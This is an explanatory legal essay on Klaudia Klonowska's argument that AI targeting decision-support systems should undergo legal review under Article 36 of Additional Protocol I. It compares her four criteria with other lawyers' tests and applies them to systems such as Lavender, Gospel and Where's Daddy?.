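# Klaudia Klonowska on legal reviews of AI decision-support systems under Article 36

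## Article 36 and the meaning of "weapon", "means" and "method" of warfare

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful to use. Lawyers call this check a legal review, and they disagree about whether states must review software that only recommends targets and leaves the decision to attack to people. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, argued that they must when the software plays a real part in decisions about the use of force. She proposed four criteria for identifying such software and wanted lawyers to replace the term "weapons review" with a review of "technologies of warfare".

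Klonowska developed the argument at the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, as a member of its DILEMA project on military AI. The institute announced the article on 12 April 2021 in *New publication on Article 36 and AI Decision-Support Systems* (2021), when a version was already available on SSRN, an online research repository. The final version, *Article 36: Review of AI Decision-Support Systems and Other Emerging Technologies of Warfare* (2022), is on pages 123 to 153 of the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law 2020* (2022). Some lawyers date the article to 2020 because it is in the volume for that year, although the volume appeared in 2022. In January 2022 Klonowska also published a shorter version of the argument on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which publishes guidance on Article 36 reviews.

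### What a review involves

A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would, "in some or all circumstances", breach the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds that state. Because the test covers "some or all" circumstances, a reviewer can approve a weapon with restrictions. In its 2006 guide to legal reviews, the ICRC describes the aim as keeping weapons that could never be used lawfully out of arsenals, and restricting those that are lawful only in some settings. The international lawyer Russell Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that picks its own targets. In tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does far worse at high speed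 on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can still approve the vehicle, with a checklist for the commanders who will use it.

The early start of the duty matters for software because much of it is first developed outside the armed forces. According to Buchan, "study" includes research that a state pays a company or university to do, though a review at that point can be light and should become more intensive once development begins. If a state builds surveillance software for its police and later decides that it would be useful in war, the duty begins with that decision. A state that buys a finished product must do its own review and cannot rely on the seller's assurances or another state's approval. This is true even if the product has existed for years, because under the ICRC guide, anything a state acquires for the first time counts as new to that state.

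The guide also tells the reviewer to begin by looking for a rule that bans or restricts the particular weapon, as treaties do for blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. If no such rule exists, the reviewer turns to the general rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. These forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, and weapons that do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. If the general rules do not cover the weapon either, the ICRC would have the reviewer consider "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience", known as the Martens clause. Buchan disagrees with this last step because he thinks state practice supports using the clause to interpret other rules, but not as a test that a weapon can fail.

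The applicable law includes human rights law and environmental law as well as IHL. In an example close to the subject of Klonowska's article, Buchan describes an army that uses AI to watch a crowded city for threats. The army's reviewer has to work out whether the right to privacy applies abroad, whether combatants have that right, and when a state may limit it in war.

Some of the most important rules are hard to apply in advance. Whether an attack would do excessive harm to civilians depends on the target, place and time, and a commander normally judges it on the spot. Under the ICRC guide, reviewers therefore assess whether forces could use the weapon lawfully in foreseeable situations, and under what conditions. They consider only normal or expected use, since people can misuse almost any weapon. Software that recommends targets is especially hard to review in advance because it has no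 blast radius to measure or fragments to examine. If it leads to a breach of IHL, it will usually do so by leading people to choose the wrong target.

The drafters did not specify who should conduct the reviews. According to the ICRC's April 2021 factsheet *Legal Review of New Weapons*, the minimum is a permanent formal procedure that is mandatory for all arms development or procurement. Buchan asks for less. He thinks a state may convene an ad hoc committee, assign the review to one official, or even let a commander on the battlefield conduct it with a legal adviser. He doubts that the last option would work for AI, because commanders seldom have the technical knowledge or the engineers at hand. In Britain, serving military lawyers conduct the reviews, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *The process adopted by the UK for conducting ‘weapon reviews’* (2016).

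Much of the later argument rests on *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* (2003) by Justin McClelland, one of those British lawyers. He drew on his job as the army officer who reviewed all land equipment for the British forces. He thought a committee, as in Sweden and Norway, brings together several kinds of expert but meets too rarely, while a single reviewer, as in the United States, can call in experts at will but may have too many weapons to review. Some delegates had wanted an international reviewing agency when they negotiated the Protocol, but McClelland thought the idea was hopeless because states would never hand over the performance data.

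### Which states conduct reviews

More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, Buchan reports, yet researchers know of fewer than 20 countries that review new weapons. The smaller figure comes from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, published in July 2019, and Buchan, writing in 2026, gives no newer one. It is consistent with a 2015 passage, quoted by Buchan, in which Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote that the vast majority of states have no review procedure. The count is uncertain because states often classify their reviews and some may conduct them without telling anyone. But a great many states would have to be conducting secret reviews to close the gap. Even if the true number were double the known one, about three quarters of the parties would still be ignoring a binding duty.

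The United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I, which contains Article 36, but both conduct reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and says it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Israel has called reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but has not called them obligatory.

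Whether the duty binds such states is disputed. The ICRC guide argues that it probably does, because a state that may not use illegal weapons has to find out which of its weapons are illegal. Buchan is more cautious because he thinks the parties' poor record and the American position both count against a customary rule. He finds a narrower duty in Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. As he understands it, this duty requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but not during its study or development, and the review need only consider IHL.

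### Two readings of "means and methods"

The drafters did not define "weapon", "means" or "method" of warfare, the terms that set the scope of Article 36. Klonowska regards this as deliberate. In her account, the drafters wanted the article to cover a wide variety of military items and feared that a state would evade a narrower wording by designing a tool, or merely labelling it, to fall outside the article.

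"Weapon" is the easiest of the three terms to apply. States mostly use it for objects meant to directly injure people or damage things. Buchan links it to the Protocol's definition of an attack, an act of violence against the adversary, and adds that states also review whole weapon systems. A sensor or program is part of a weapon system if it is integral to that system. He therefore counts Israel's entire Iron Dome air defence, including its software, as one weapon system, because it runs in an unbroken chain from spotting an incoming missile to firing at it. A program that sends its results to an analyst's screen is not part of such a chain, so if Article 36 applies to it at all, it will most likely be as a "means" or "method".

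Historically, lawyers often read "means" and "method" as a pair, with "means" referring to a weapon's design and "method" to how a force uses it. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which the 2006 guide quotes, illustrates the pairing with poison, which is unlawful in itself, and with an accurate weapon used against civilians, where only the method is unlawful. If every part of Article 36 refers to some weapon, a program that is not part of one matters to the review only to the extent that it changes how people use a weapon. The ICRC's factsheet, from the same month in which the Asser Institute announced Klonowska's article, still uses the pairing.

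In the past two decades, some writers have instead read the words separately, so that "means" can include equipment that is not a weapon. Klonowska credits McClelland with much of the influence behind this reading. She and Buchan both quote his definition, which covers such items if they have "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force to which they ...". His example is a mine clearance vehicle, which harms no one but lets an army advance.

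McClelland proposed that "means" and "methods" could "be read together" in practice, and his definition covers both. Klonowska's blog post and Buchan's article present it as a definition of "means" alone. The discrepancy does little to weaken Klonowska's case, since McClelland plainly did bring unarmed equipment within Article 36, but it makes him a weaker authority for the idea that the two words have separate meanings.

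McClelland also discussed communications systems, which by 2003 could already collate and analyse information as well as pass it along. He wrote that a system that analyses target data and then provides a target solution is an integral part of the targeting decision and falls within "means or method of warfare". A system falls outside if it only relays data, or plots the positions of military formations on a display without altering the content. McClelland was a serving weapons reviewer, but he said that his opinion did not necessarily reflect the British government's. Klonowska's article, published some 18 years later, uses criteria that draw a similar line between processing information and merely showing it.

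Writers also disagree about how much military routine the word "method" covers. Klonowska gives perfidy and starvation as examples, and Buchan gives high-altitude bombing and attacks by swarms of drones. McClelland excluded tactics, techniques, procedures and rules of engagement because they vary with each operation. Three years later, the ICRC guide expressly included the use of weapons under doctrine, tactics and rules of engagement. Jevglevskaja's *Interpreting Article 36* (2021) takes a middle position, counting tactics and procedures as methods if a force resorts to them "on a structural basis". That would exclude a single officer's improvisation. It might well include an army's standing practice of drawing its targets from a program's list, though Jevglevskaja limits the object of review as a whole to technology that people design or use to cause damage or injury.

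States themselves have acknowledged this uncertainty. In 2017 the Netherlands and Switzerland submitted a joint working paper on weapons reviews to the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. They were definite on some points, for instance that a targeting sensor a state buys and installs as part of a missile system must be included in the review of that system. But they wrote that what else counts as "means" besides weapons, and so needs a review, "is up for debate". The admission carries some weight because the two governments were explaining how reviews should work and had no evident reason to make the law look vaguer than it was.

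### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapon systems

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to filter or analyse data and gives people information, predictions or recommendations, leaving the final decision to them. An autonomous weapon system, once someone activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The difference is that a person must act on a decision-support system's output before anyone uses force. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in the SIPRI report *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, illustrate this with a system that mistakes a civilian for a combatant. An autonomous weapon would attack the civilian unless something prevented it, whereas a decision-support system would pass the mistake to its user, and harm would follow only if the user believed it and acted on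 it.

The presence of AI does not mark the boundary. Some writers class landmines as autonomous weapons, and a landmine contains no AI at all.

The two kinds of system also occupy different parts of the targeting cycle, the sequence of work that leads up to an attack and follows it. Armed forces divide the cycle in various ways. Blanchard and Bruun use four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing how to attack them, executing the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase. Decision-support systems can help throughout, although Blanchard and Bruun consider their use in setting goals more aspiration than reality so far. In the identification phase, such a system might list possible targets by comparing people's daily movements with those of known suspects. During execution, it might alert an operator that a target has arrived at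 a particular location, as an Israeli system called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does. Afterwards, it might help estimate the damage.

In practice, a system can move between the categories of decision-support system and autonomous weapon. The American Patriot air defence missile has a manual mode, in which a human operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun also warn that people who work fast and trust the machine too much may end up approving whatever it recommends. Human approval then becomes a formality, and the decision-support system in effect works as an autonomous weapon.

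The Patriot is an easy case under Article 36 because a missile battery is a weapon system in either mode. Blanchard and Bruun likewise have no doubt that autonomous weapon systems need a legal review, but they find the position of decision-support systems "less clear". The doubt is greatest for software that is separate from any launcher, such as a program that compiles names for intelligence officers to approve.

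## Klonowska's argument and her four criteria for review

Klonowska argues in two texts that AI decision-support systems should undergo legal review. In the abstract of her *Yearbook* article, *Article 36*, she gives four criteria for deciding whether an item needs such a review. In her January 2022 post for the ICRC's blog, she argues for the same conclusion but words two of the criteria quite differently.

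In outline, Klonowska argues that the drafters of Article 36 left its terms open on purpose, and that states have since begun to review things that do harm only indirectly, such as malicious code. Because AI decision-support systems also contribute indirectly to harm, she concludes that states should review them too, and that lawyers should call the object of review "technologies of warfare".

### What the open wording can show

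Even if the drafters avoided definitions on purpose, an undefined term supports arguments for excluding advisory software as much as arguments for including it. Klonowska quotes the Dutch and Swiss remark that the scope of "means" is "up for debate", but that remark is consistent with either view.

She seems to have noticed the gap. The abstract that the Asser Institute posted in April 2021 only lists the criteria, but in the published version she adds that she derived them from a detailed analysis of how states conceive of weapons, means and methods. Such state practice is better evidence than the drafters' silence, because later practice counts in treaty interpretation if it shows that the parties agree on a meaning. However, little of it is available, because few states seem to conduct reviews and those that do often classify them. Buchan notes that the United States reviews only weapons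 and weapon systems, not other means and methods.

### The cyber precedent

Her main evidence that practice has changed comes from cyber operations. She cites Rule 110 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 expert study of how international law applies to such operations. The rule requires states to ensure that their "cyber means of warfare" comply with the law of armed conflict. The experts were not speaking for governments, but Klonowska writes in the blog post that many states have followed suit.

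Malicious code interests Klonowska because it looks nothing like a weapon and does its harm through a chain of effects. The Stuxnet worm, for instance, sent instructions to the control system of an Iranian nuclear plant, which then spun the plant's centrifuges until they were damaged. If Article 36 covers such code, a tool can come under review even if it causes harm only indirectly.

Some state practice supports her. Austria took the position in 2024 that Article 36 requires reviews of new cyber means, including software for conducting attacks, according to *Means and methods of cyber warfare*, a page by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia. A 2018 US Air Force regulation requires reviews of "relevant cyber capabilities", although it also states that cyber capabilities are not weapons. This is perhaps the most helpful example for Klonowska because it shows an armed force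 reviewing software that it does not consider a weapon, but the requirement comes from American policy rather than Article 36.

All of this practice concerns software that does something to the enemy. The Tallinn experts defined cyber means of warfare as those used, or intended to be used, to injure people or damage objects, and they counted some losses of function as damage. CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare* treats the exact definition of a cyber weapon as unsettled, but includes at least tools capable of "attacks", meaning acts of violence. The Air Force's definition is broader and covers code for disrupting or manipulating an adversary's information or networks.

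A program that recommends targets to its own side does none of these things. Stuxnet caused harm through machines that carried out their instructions, whereas a person can reject a recommendation. The cyber precedent therefore helps Klonowska show that harm need not be direct, but she needs a further argument to cover harm that depends on a human decision.

Jeffrey Biller and Michael Schmitt rejected even the cyber part of the argument before Klonowska made it, in *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations* (2019). Schmitt had edited the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, so he was departing from the view of its experts. He and Biller looked for a feature shared by everything that lawyers accept as a means of warfare, from bullets to nerve agents. They settled on the ability to produce a "terminal effect", meaning that the thing itself injures or damages the target, with no other device or action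 in between. Code fails this test because it is only a set of instructions, and the computer that receives them does the damage.

Biller and Schmitt compared code to a message from an air traffic controller. The controller tells a pilot with a faulty altimeter that the plane is at 2,000 feet when it is at 500, and the plane crashes. The controller is responsible, but nobody would call the message a weapon. The comparison is awkward for Klonowska, because a targeting recommendation is also a message. They would also exclude an aircraft that only monitors enemy signals, which is close to what many decision-support systems do with data.

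David P. Fidler, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to their test, using the example of biological weapons. People find smallpox abhorrent because of everything that follows from an infection, in the body and in society, so he suggested that lawyers should also consider indirect effects when they classify cyber capabilities.

States also seem open to the idea that code can be a means of warfare. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog found that most published government papers on the subject refer to "cyber means and methods of warfare" and seem to favour judging each case separately. But none explains how to tell a means from a method, so Klonowska can draw little from them.

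Klonowska may not need to show that decision-support systems are means of warfare. According to Buchan, she implies that they are but concludes that, for Article 36, it is enough that they are methods. Biller and Schmitt themselves accept that some cyber operations can be methods. Since Article 36 expressly covers methods, any state party to the Protocol would still have to review the systems on that basis. The review would then have to examine how an army uses the system, because testing the system alone would not be enough.

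### The "co-production of hostilities"

Klonowska uses the idea of the "co-production of hostilities" to deal with the human decision. In the article's abstract, she describes a long chain of decisions involving people and machines, in which a decision-support system can play a critical role without attacking anything. In the blog post, she writes that such a system takes part in hostilities together with operators, soldiers and commanders, in the sense that "the same outcome cannot be achieved without their use".

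This argument has some merit. An officer who chooses from a list of a hundred names can reject any of them, but whoever or whatever compiled the list has already ruled out everyone else.

Taken literally, however, the test in the blog post is far too broad. It would cover fuel, because an air strike cannot happen without it, and Klonowska presumably does not want fuel reviewed. Biller and Schmitt discuss a closer case, in which an army transmits fake enemy messages to lure soldiers into an ambush. The soldiers would not have died without the transmissions, but Biller and Schmitt do not count the transmitter as a means of warfare, because the weapons used in the ambush killed them. Co-production gives Klonowska a reason to review more than weapons, but she needs her four criteria to decide what else to include.

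Klonowska prefers the term "technologies of warfare", which she notes the ICRC also uses, because "weapons review" makes unarmed items sound exempt. She also complains that the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons discusses only AI in weapons. That leaves no suitable forum for discussing decision aids, or biomedical technologies that improve soldiers' physical or mental abilities.

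A new name may well correct a bad habit, but it cannot expand the duty to review, since states agreed to review weapons, means and methods. The name also fits methods rather badly, because starvation, which Klonowska gives as an example of a method, requires no technology.

### The two versions of the criteria

According to the article's abstract, a state should not deploy an item that meets all four criteria until it has carefully examined the item's legality. Klonowska does not say there whether an item that meets only three needs a review, but presumably it does not, since the criteria are meant to determine which items do.

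| | *Yearbook* article | ICRC blog post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poses a challenge to the application of IHL | Risks a breach of international law |
| 2 | Is integral to military decision-making | Is integral to military decision-making and operations |
| 3 | Has a significant impact on military operations | Provides actionable information for decisions and operations |
| 4 | Contributes to critical offensive capabilities | Has an intended use in the conduct of hostilities |

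The fourth criterion is wider in the blog post than in the article. A program that advises an air defence crew on which incoming missiles to shoot down adds nothing obvious to the force's offensive capability, but the crew certainly uses it in the conduct of hostilities. The wider wording fits the Protocol better, because the Protocol's definition of an attack includes violence in defence. The article's wording is closer to McClelland's definition of means of warfare, which also refers to offensive capability.

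The third criterion, by contrast, is mostly narrower in the post. Many kinds of equipment have a significant impact on operations, including some that provide no information, such as McClelland's mine clearance vehicle or a drug that keeps pilots awake.

In the post, Klonowska wants the reviewer to consider "principally" whether the item interprets, translates or filters information before people receive it. "Principally" allows for other things, and she names human enhancement as a candidate for review. But a reviewer who applied the criterion strictly would have to exclude the pilots' drug. The new wording suits decision-support systems much better than it suits the "other emerging technologies" in the article's title.

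The post is less clear about whether the first criterion is still a requirement. Klonowska says the second applies to unarmed items "including those capable of fully complying" with the law. This seems to mean that legally risky items go straight to review, while the rest must meet the other three criteria. Yet in her closing summary she again requires a risk of noncompliance, together with use in critical decisions and a significant effect on the information.

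The two passages are compatible if "capable of fully complying" means only that a program has some lawful use, since there can still be a risk that it will be used unlawfully. On that reading, the first criterion is still necessary, but almost any targeting tool would meet it.

### Facial recognition and a plain video feed

Klonowska's main example in the blog post is facial-recognition software. Developers create the algorithm, and an armed force later includes it in software that compares faces from a drone's camera with a database of known or suspected terrorists. The software gives recommendations to soldiers or drone operators.

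Even if no treaty bans such matching outright, the software meets the first criterion if its intended use could lead to breaches of the law. Klonowska suggests it could by imagining a version that tends to misidentify certain women, so that a small percentage of the targets are the wrong people. An operator who trusts a wrong match may attack a civilian.

The software's role determines whether it meets the second criterion. Klonowska accepts that an army might run a learning program alongside its operations to improve the program's accuracy over time. The program would become integral once the army relied on its matches in targeting decisions.

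The third criterion is easy to meet in either version. The software reduces a crowd of faces to a name, and if operators act on that name, it affects operations too. It also meets both versions of the fourth if the army wants it for finding people to attack, but the same algorithm would fail if the army used it only to check staff at an office entrance.

If the system did no matching and only showed the operator the drone's video, the operator could still mistake a civilian for a suspect and would still rely on the video when deciding whether to attack. A plain video feed could therefore meet the first, second and fourth criteria. It fails the third as worded in the post, because it displays information without interpreting it. It would probably meet the article's version of the third, since live drone video can have a very significant impact on operations. Klonowska had good reason to change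 the article's wording, because under it a state might have to review every camera and perhaps even binoculars.

The boundary between displaying and processing is vague in places. Some cameras sharpen a dim picture, and others draw a box around anything that moves. The box shows the operator where to look without identifying anyone. Klonowska quotes a SIPRI report according to which a surveillance system may need a review if it "collects and processes information used in the targeting process". Under that wording, drawing the box might be enough for a camera to need a review. She does not say how much processing makes information "actionable".

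### Automation bias and de-skilling

Klonowska supports her second criterion with two ideas, automation bias and de-skilling. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there are reasons to doubt it. De-skilling is the loss of an ability that people no longer practise because a machine does the work. In the blog post, she uses both to explain how a system can become integral to a decision that formally belongs to a person.

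With facial recognition, an analyst might at first compare every match with the photograph, find that nearly all are right, and begin to check fewer of them. New analysts would then arrive who have never had to compare faces themselves. After a few years, they would still have the authority to reject a match, but neither the habit of checking nor much skill at it.

The post mentions both ideas in one sentence and offers no evidence about soldiers. Taylor Woodcock, Klonowska's colleague on the DILEMA project, described a related problem in work that the Asser Institute summarised. AI systems find correlations, but people may read their output as evidence of a cause.

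*Techno-Legal Tinkering in War*, Klonowska's (2026) doctoral thesis, later drew on interviews with American and Dutch military practitioners. She found that users struggle to contest and verify every output, which supports her earlier worry about over-reliance. But she also found that users get frustrated with the confidence scores that some systems attach to results, and that armed forces have experimented with preset thresholds to stop people from rejecting the systems. Reviewers should therefore take over-reliance seriously, but they cannot assume that it will happen.

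### Difficulties in applying the criteria

Klonowska excludes cyber espionage from Article 36 because it is "merely a passive collection of information", but she includes technologies that can turn such collection into "active disruption". An intelligence analysis program that searches intercepted calls for possible targets disrupts nothing, so she has to explain why it needs review if the program that intercepted the calls does not.

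Her best answer is the third criterion, which the second program meets because it changes the information and gives people something to act on, while the first only gathers it. This distinction is sensible, but the cyber precedent does not support it, and this is the point where she most needs support. Under the Tallinn experts' definition, a spying tool is not a means of warfare if nobody intends it to injure people or damage anything. The same reasoning would exclude a program that only recommends targets.

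The first criterion creates a different problem because it seems to require a legal assessment before the review begins. In the blog post, Klonowska divides it into two questions: whether existing law expressly prohibits the item, and whether its intended use could violate other rules. The ICRC guide has reviewers ask much the same questions during the review. A state that answered no to both would either have done most of the review already or have found an excuse to skip it. Article 36 contains no such condition, so a new rifle of ordinary design needs a review even if everybody expects it to pass.

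Klonowska could reply that she means only a quick screening. The article's wording supports this reading, since an item can pose "a challenge to the application" of IHL without anyone having decided that it is unlawful. But a quick screening would exclude very little. Her thesis describes the effect of AI decision-support systems on legal compliance as highly contextual, so an official could seldom rule out a problem in advance. She could probably drop the first criterion for targeting software with almost no effect.

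"Integral" is hard to apply because the review comes before use, but people may start to depend on a program only after using it for a while. Klonowska partly avoids this difficulty by referring to intended use, and reviewers already base their assessments on normal or expected use. This works for an army that buys facial-recognition software to choose targets, but less well for one that buys it to check its analysts' judgments and finds two years later that they no longer form their own.

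Reviewers could address this by considering how much dependence they can foresee, whatever the buyer intends. They could then attach conditions to their approval, such as requiring a trained analyst to confirm each match from another source. These conditions help only if the armed forces follow them. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that Israel's Lavender and Gospel targeting systems could, in principle, pass a formal Article 36 review, and that the problem lies less in their design than in how forces use them. If that is right, civilians might gain little from the reviews even if Klonowska wins the argument about scope.

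## Whether other lawyers and states treat targeting software as a means of warfare

Some lawyers cite Klonowska's article without accepting, or even discussing, its argument. Wolf's *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025) cites it once, in the first footnote, for a definition of decision-support systems. Wolf's subject is Article 57 of the Protocol, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. Blanchard and Bruun cite Klonowska on the question of scope but do not adopt her answer.

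Buchan engages with Klonowska's answer only in a footnote. He agrees that states must review software that recommends targets, but he bases this on McClelland's definition of means of warfare and a 2017 SIPRI report by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen, rather than on Klonowska's four criteria.

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, share Klonowska's main worry. They argue that these systems increasingly help identify, select and nominate targets, and that regulators have overlooked them because they seem only to assist people. This supports her premise that advice can influence an attack, but a tool can do so without being a means or method of warfare in the legal sense.

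### Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy?

Buchan tests his view on three systems that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza since 2023. One of them, Lavender, searches data about Gaza's residents for suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to a rare detailed account published in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, which Wolf summarises, Lavender learned from data about known members and scored almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Signs that raised the score included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. Anyone who scored above a set threshold became a proposed target.

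Gospel does similar work for buildings and other structures. "Where's Daddy?" tracks people who are already on a target list and alerts operators when they reach home, reportedly because attacking people at home works better than attacking them in tunnels or bunkers.

Buchan and Wolf both rely on the magazine's report about Lavender, but they describe the human role very differently. In Buchan's account, analysts examine whether the people Lavender has marked are lawful targets, and more senior intelligence officers decide whom to attack. Other staff then choose the time, place and weapon. In Wolf's account, an operator checks only that the person is male before adding him to the target list.

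The facts are also in dispute. Israel has responded to the press reports by arguing that, in its wider targeting process, people verify targets just as they would without AI. Wolf therefore uses the magazine's account as an illustration, without assuming it is true.

Somebody also has to set Lavender's threshold. Wolf explains the choice with invented numbers. Suppose 99 per cent of the people who fully match a system's profile of a militant are militants, but only half of all militants match it fully. If the system proposes only full matches, one proposal in a hundred will be wrong and it will miss half the militants. If the army accepts a 90 per cent match, the system will propose more militants but also more civilians. Officials make this choice before any analyst sees a name, and it affects everyone in the data.

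### Buchan's test

Buchan asks whether equipment directly affects a force's offensive capability. The answer depends on how the equipment works and what it will do on the battlefield. To apply this test, he relies on Boulanin and Verbruggen, who write that a surveillance system needs a review if it processes information for targeting.

He concludes that Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy? are means of warfare because they help people identify enemy forces and structures, even though people take the final decision. In his view, AI systems that map the terrain, or that ships and aircraft use for navigation, are not means of warfare.

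Buchan's exclusion of navigation systems is sensible, but it does not really follow from McClelland's definition. A navigation system that gets a bomber to its target seems to contribute at least as directly to an attack as McClelland's mine clearance vehicle. Buchan can exclude it only because he relies on the SIPRI sentence, which is about information for targeting. Even that sentence would cover a map if officers used it to pick targets.

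Buchan's agreement with Klonowska also gives her less support than independent agreement would, because the two lawyers rely largely on the same material. Klonowska's 2022 blog post quotes the same definition from McClelland and the same SIPRI sentence. Buchan also cites a 2023 article by Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders on reviews of autonomous weapons. That adds more authors to Klonowska's side of the debate, but she most needs evidence that states read Article 36 this way, and the article does not supply it.

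### Applying Klonowska's criteria to the same systems

Klonowska's criteria would very probably cover all three Israeli systems too. Lavender clearly creates a risk of unlawful attacks, because the signs it uses are only indirect evidence that someone is a militant. It reduces a mass of data to names, which the army uses to decide whom to attack. The same reasoning applies to Gospel, which identifies buildings as targets.

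Where's Daddy? is a slightly harder case because it adds less to the information it receives. If it only reports that a phone has arrived at an address, it resembles an ordinary tracking device. Still, it selects the relevant moment from a stream of location data and gives operators something to act on, which should be enough to meet the third criterion as the blog post words it. It easily meets the first because, as Wolf observes, attacking people at home would appear to maximise the harm to others.

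The two tests differ mainly in how much they depend on what people do with the output. Klonowska requires the software to be integral to decision-making. If analysts treated Lavender's names as leads and investigated each person from scratch, an army could argue that the software was useful but not integral. It could hardly argue this if analysts checked only the person's sex. Buchan's test gives the same result in both cases, so it is easier to use before deployment, when a reviewer can only guess how much analysts will rely on the software.

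Both tests exclude ordinary navigation aids, though for different reasons. A bomber's navigation system affects operations and adds to offensive capability, so it would meet two of the criteria in *Article 36*, but it fails another because it plays no part in choosing the target.

Mapping software is harder to classify. During the Kosovo war, NATO struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it mistook the building for another one, an example Wolf discusses. Mapping software that supplies target locations could cause the same kind of error. Klonowska's criteria could cover such software if officers relied on it to decide what to hit, whereas Buchan excludes terrain mapping as a category. He would presumably make an exception for mapping software that also marks buildings as military, since it then does what Gospel does.

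Neither Buchan's test nor the fourth criterion in Klonowska's article gives a clear answer for software that estimates how many civilians an attack would kill. The software doesn't find enemies, and a high estimate may stop an attack, so it is odd to say that it adds to offensive capability. Yet an estimate that is too low could lead a commander to approve an unlawful attack, which makes the software an obvious candidate for review. The SIPRI sentence and the wider fourth criterion in Klonowska's blog post would both include it.

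Defensive systems are another difficulty for a test based on offensive capability. An article in the Israeli law journal JUSTICE accepts that Article 36 covers AI improvements to munitions such as the Spike missile, but says one might question whether Iron Dome needs a review. Buchan avoids the problem by treating Iron Dome as a weapon system, but he could not classify a separate program that only advised an air defence crew that way.

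### The case for exclusion

The case against reviewing targeting software under Article 36 is stronger than supporters of review tend to acknowledge. Biller and Schmitt proposed in 2019 that a means of warfare must itself produce the harmful effect. A program that recommends a target fails this test because it injures nobody and damages nothing. A rifle also does nothing until a person decides to fire, but the rifle then does the harm, whereas Lavender has produced its recommendation before anyone chooses a weapon.

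The software also does a job that people have always done. In a 2024 post on Gospel and Lavender, which Wolf quotes, Schmitt pointed out that an analyst could do it manually, though usually more slowly and less comprehensively. Nobody thinks Article 36 requires a state to review an intelligence officer or a card index of suspects, so a lawyer who favours exclusion can fairly ask why doing the same work faster should make the software a means of warfare.

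If Article 36 covers targeting software, it is also unclear where the duty to review stops. Targeting staff use weather forecasts, satellite pictures and spreadsheets, all of which involve collecting and processing information. States that seldom review even their weapons are unlikely to review all of these, and interpreting Article 36 to require it may make them take the duty less seriously.

Even if Article 36 did not apply, other law would still govern the software. Wolf argues that the duty to verify targets under Article 57 covers every stage at which a mistake could endanger civilians, including the decision to use AI, the choice of signs that mark someone as a militant, and the threshold. If Wolf is right, an army must already measure how often its software is wrong, where feasible, whether or not the software counts as a "means of warfare".

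Article 57 is only a partial substitute. It applies to those who plan or decide on attacks, and an engineer who chose the software's inputs two years earlier is not obviously one of them. It also requires only feasible precautions, and on Wolf's reading a state may weigh the military disadvantage of a precaution against the civilians it would save. Article 36 has no such exception, so if it applies, the state must determine whether using the software would be lawful, even if this is slow and expensive.

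The argument that targeting software is not a "means" of warfare is also much stronger than the argument that it is not a "method". In a passage on error rates, Wolf treats software that classifies people, together with the operators who check its output, as a method of warfare. If the errors are extremely frequent and the operators do not correct them, using the method may amount to an indiscriminate attack. Calling this a method seems right, and it does not depend on whether the software itself does damage. A card index as large as Lavender, with a fixed rule for turning entries into targets, might also be a method.

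### "Means" or "methods"

It therefore matters whether Klonowska relies on "means" or "methods". Buchan reads her as ultimately relying on methods, citing pages 130 and 131 of her article. She does not choose between the two in the abstract of *Article 36*, and in the blog post she lists "algorithmic codes" among the new means of warfare, which suggests the opposite reading. She may not have thought the choice very important, since her term "technologies of warfare" would cover both.

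According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC told the UN Secretary-General in April 2025 that decision-support systems built into weapon platforms are means of warfare, while those that influence how forces use weapons are methods. Both kinds need a review. Lavender is not part of any weapon platform, so under this distinction it would most naturally be a method, although Buchan calls it a means.

The label may affect what the reviewer examines. A review of Lavender as a method would have to cover the software as well as the threshold, the time analysts have for each name, and what they check.

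The ICRC's position is the most authoritative support for Klonowska's conclusion because the ICRC publishes guidance on legal reviews. But the ICRC cannot bind states, and Blanchard and Bruun say that states and experts have not yet addressed the question systematically.

### What states review

Israel is not a party to the Protocol, so Buchan's conclusion about its three systems does not mean that Israel has breached Article 36. On his reading, Israel had at most a narrower duty under the Geneva Conventions to check the systems against IHL before using them. His conclusion matters more for a state party that builds or buys similar systems.

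The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. A 1979 US Army regulation, which Buchan quotes, defines a weapon system to include the components a weapon needs to operate, but only those with "a direct injuring or damaging effect". That wording plainly excludes a program like Lavender, and it might exclude even the targeting software inside a missile.

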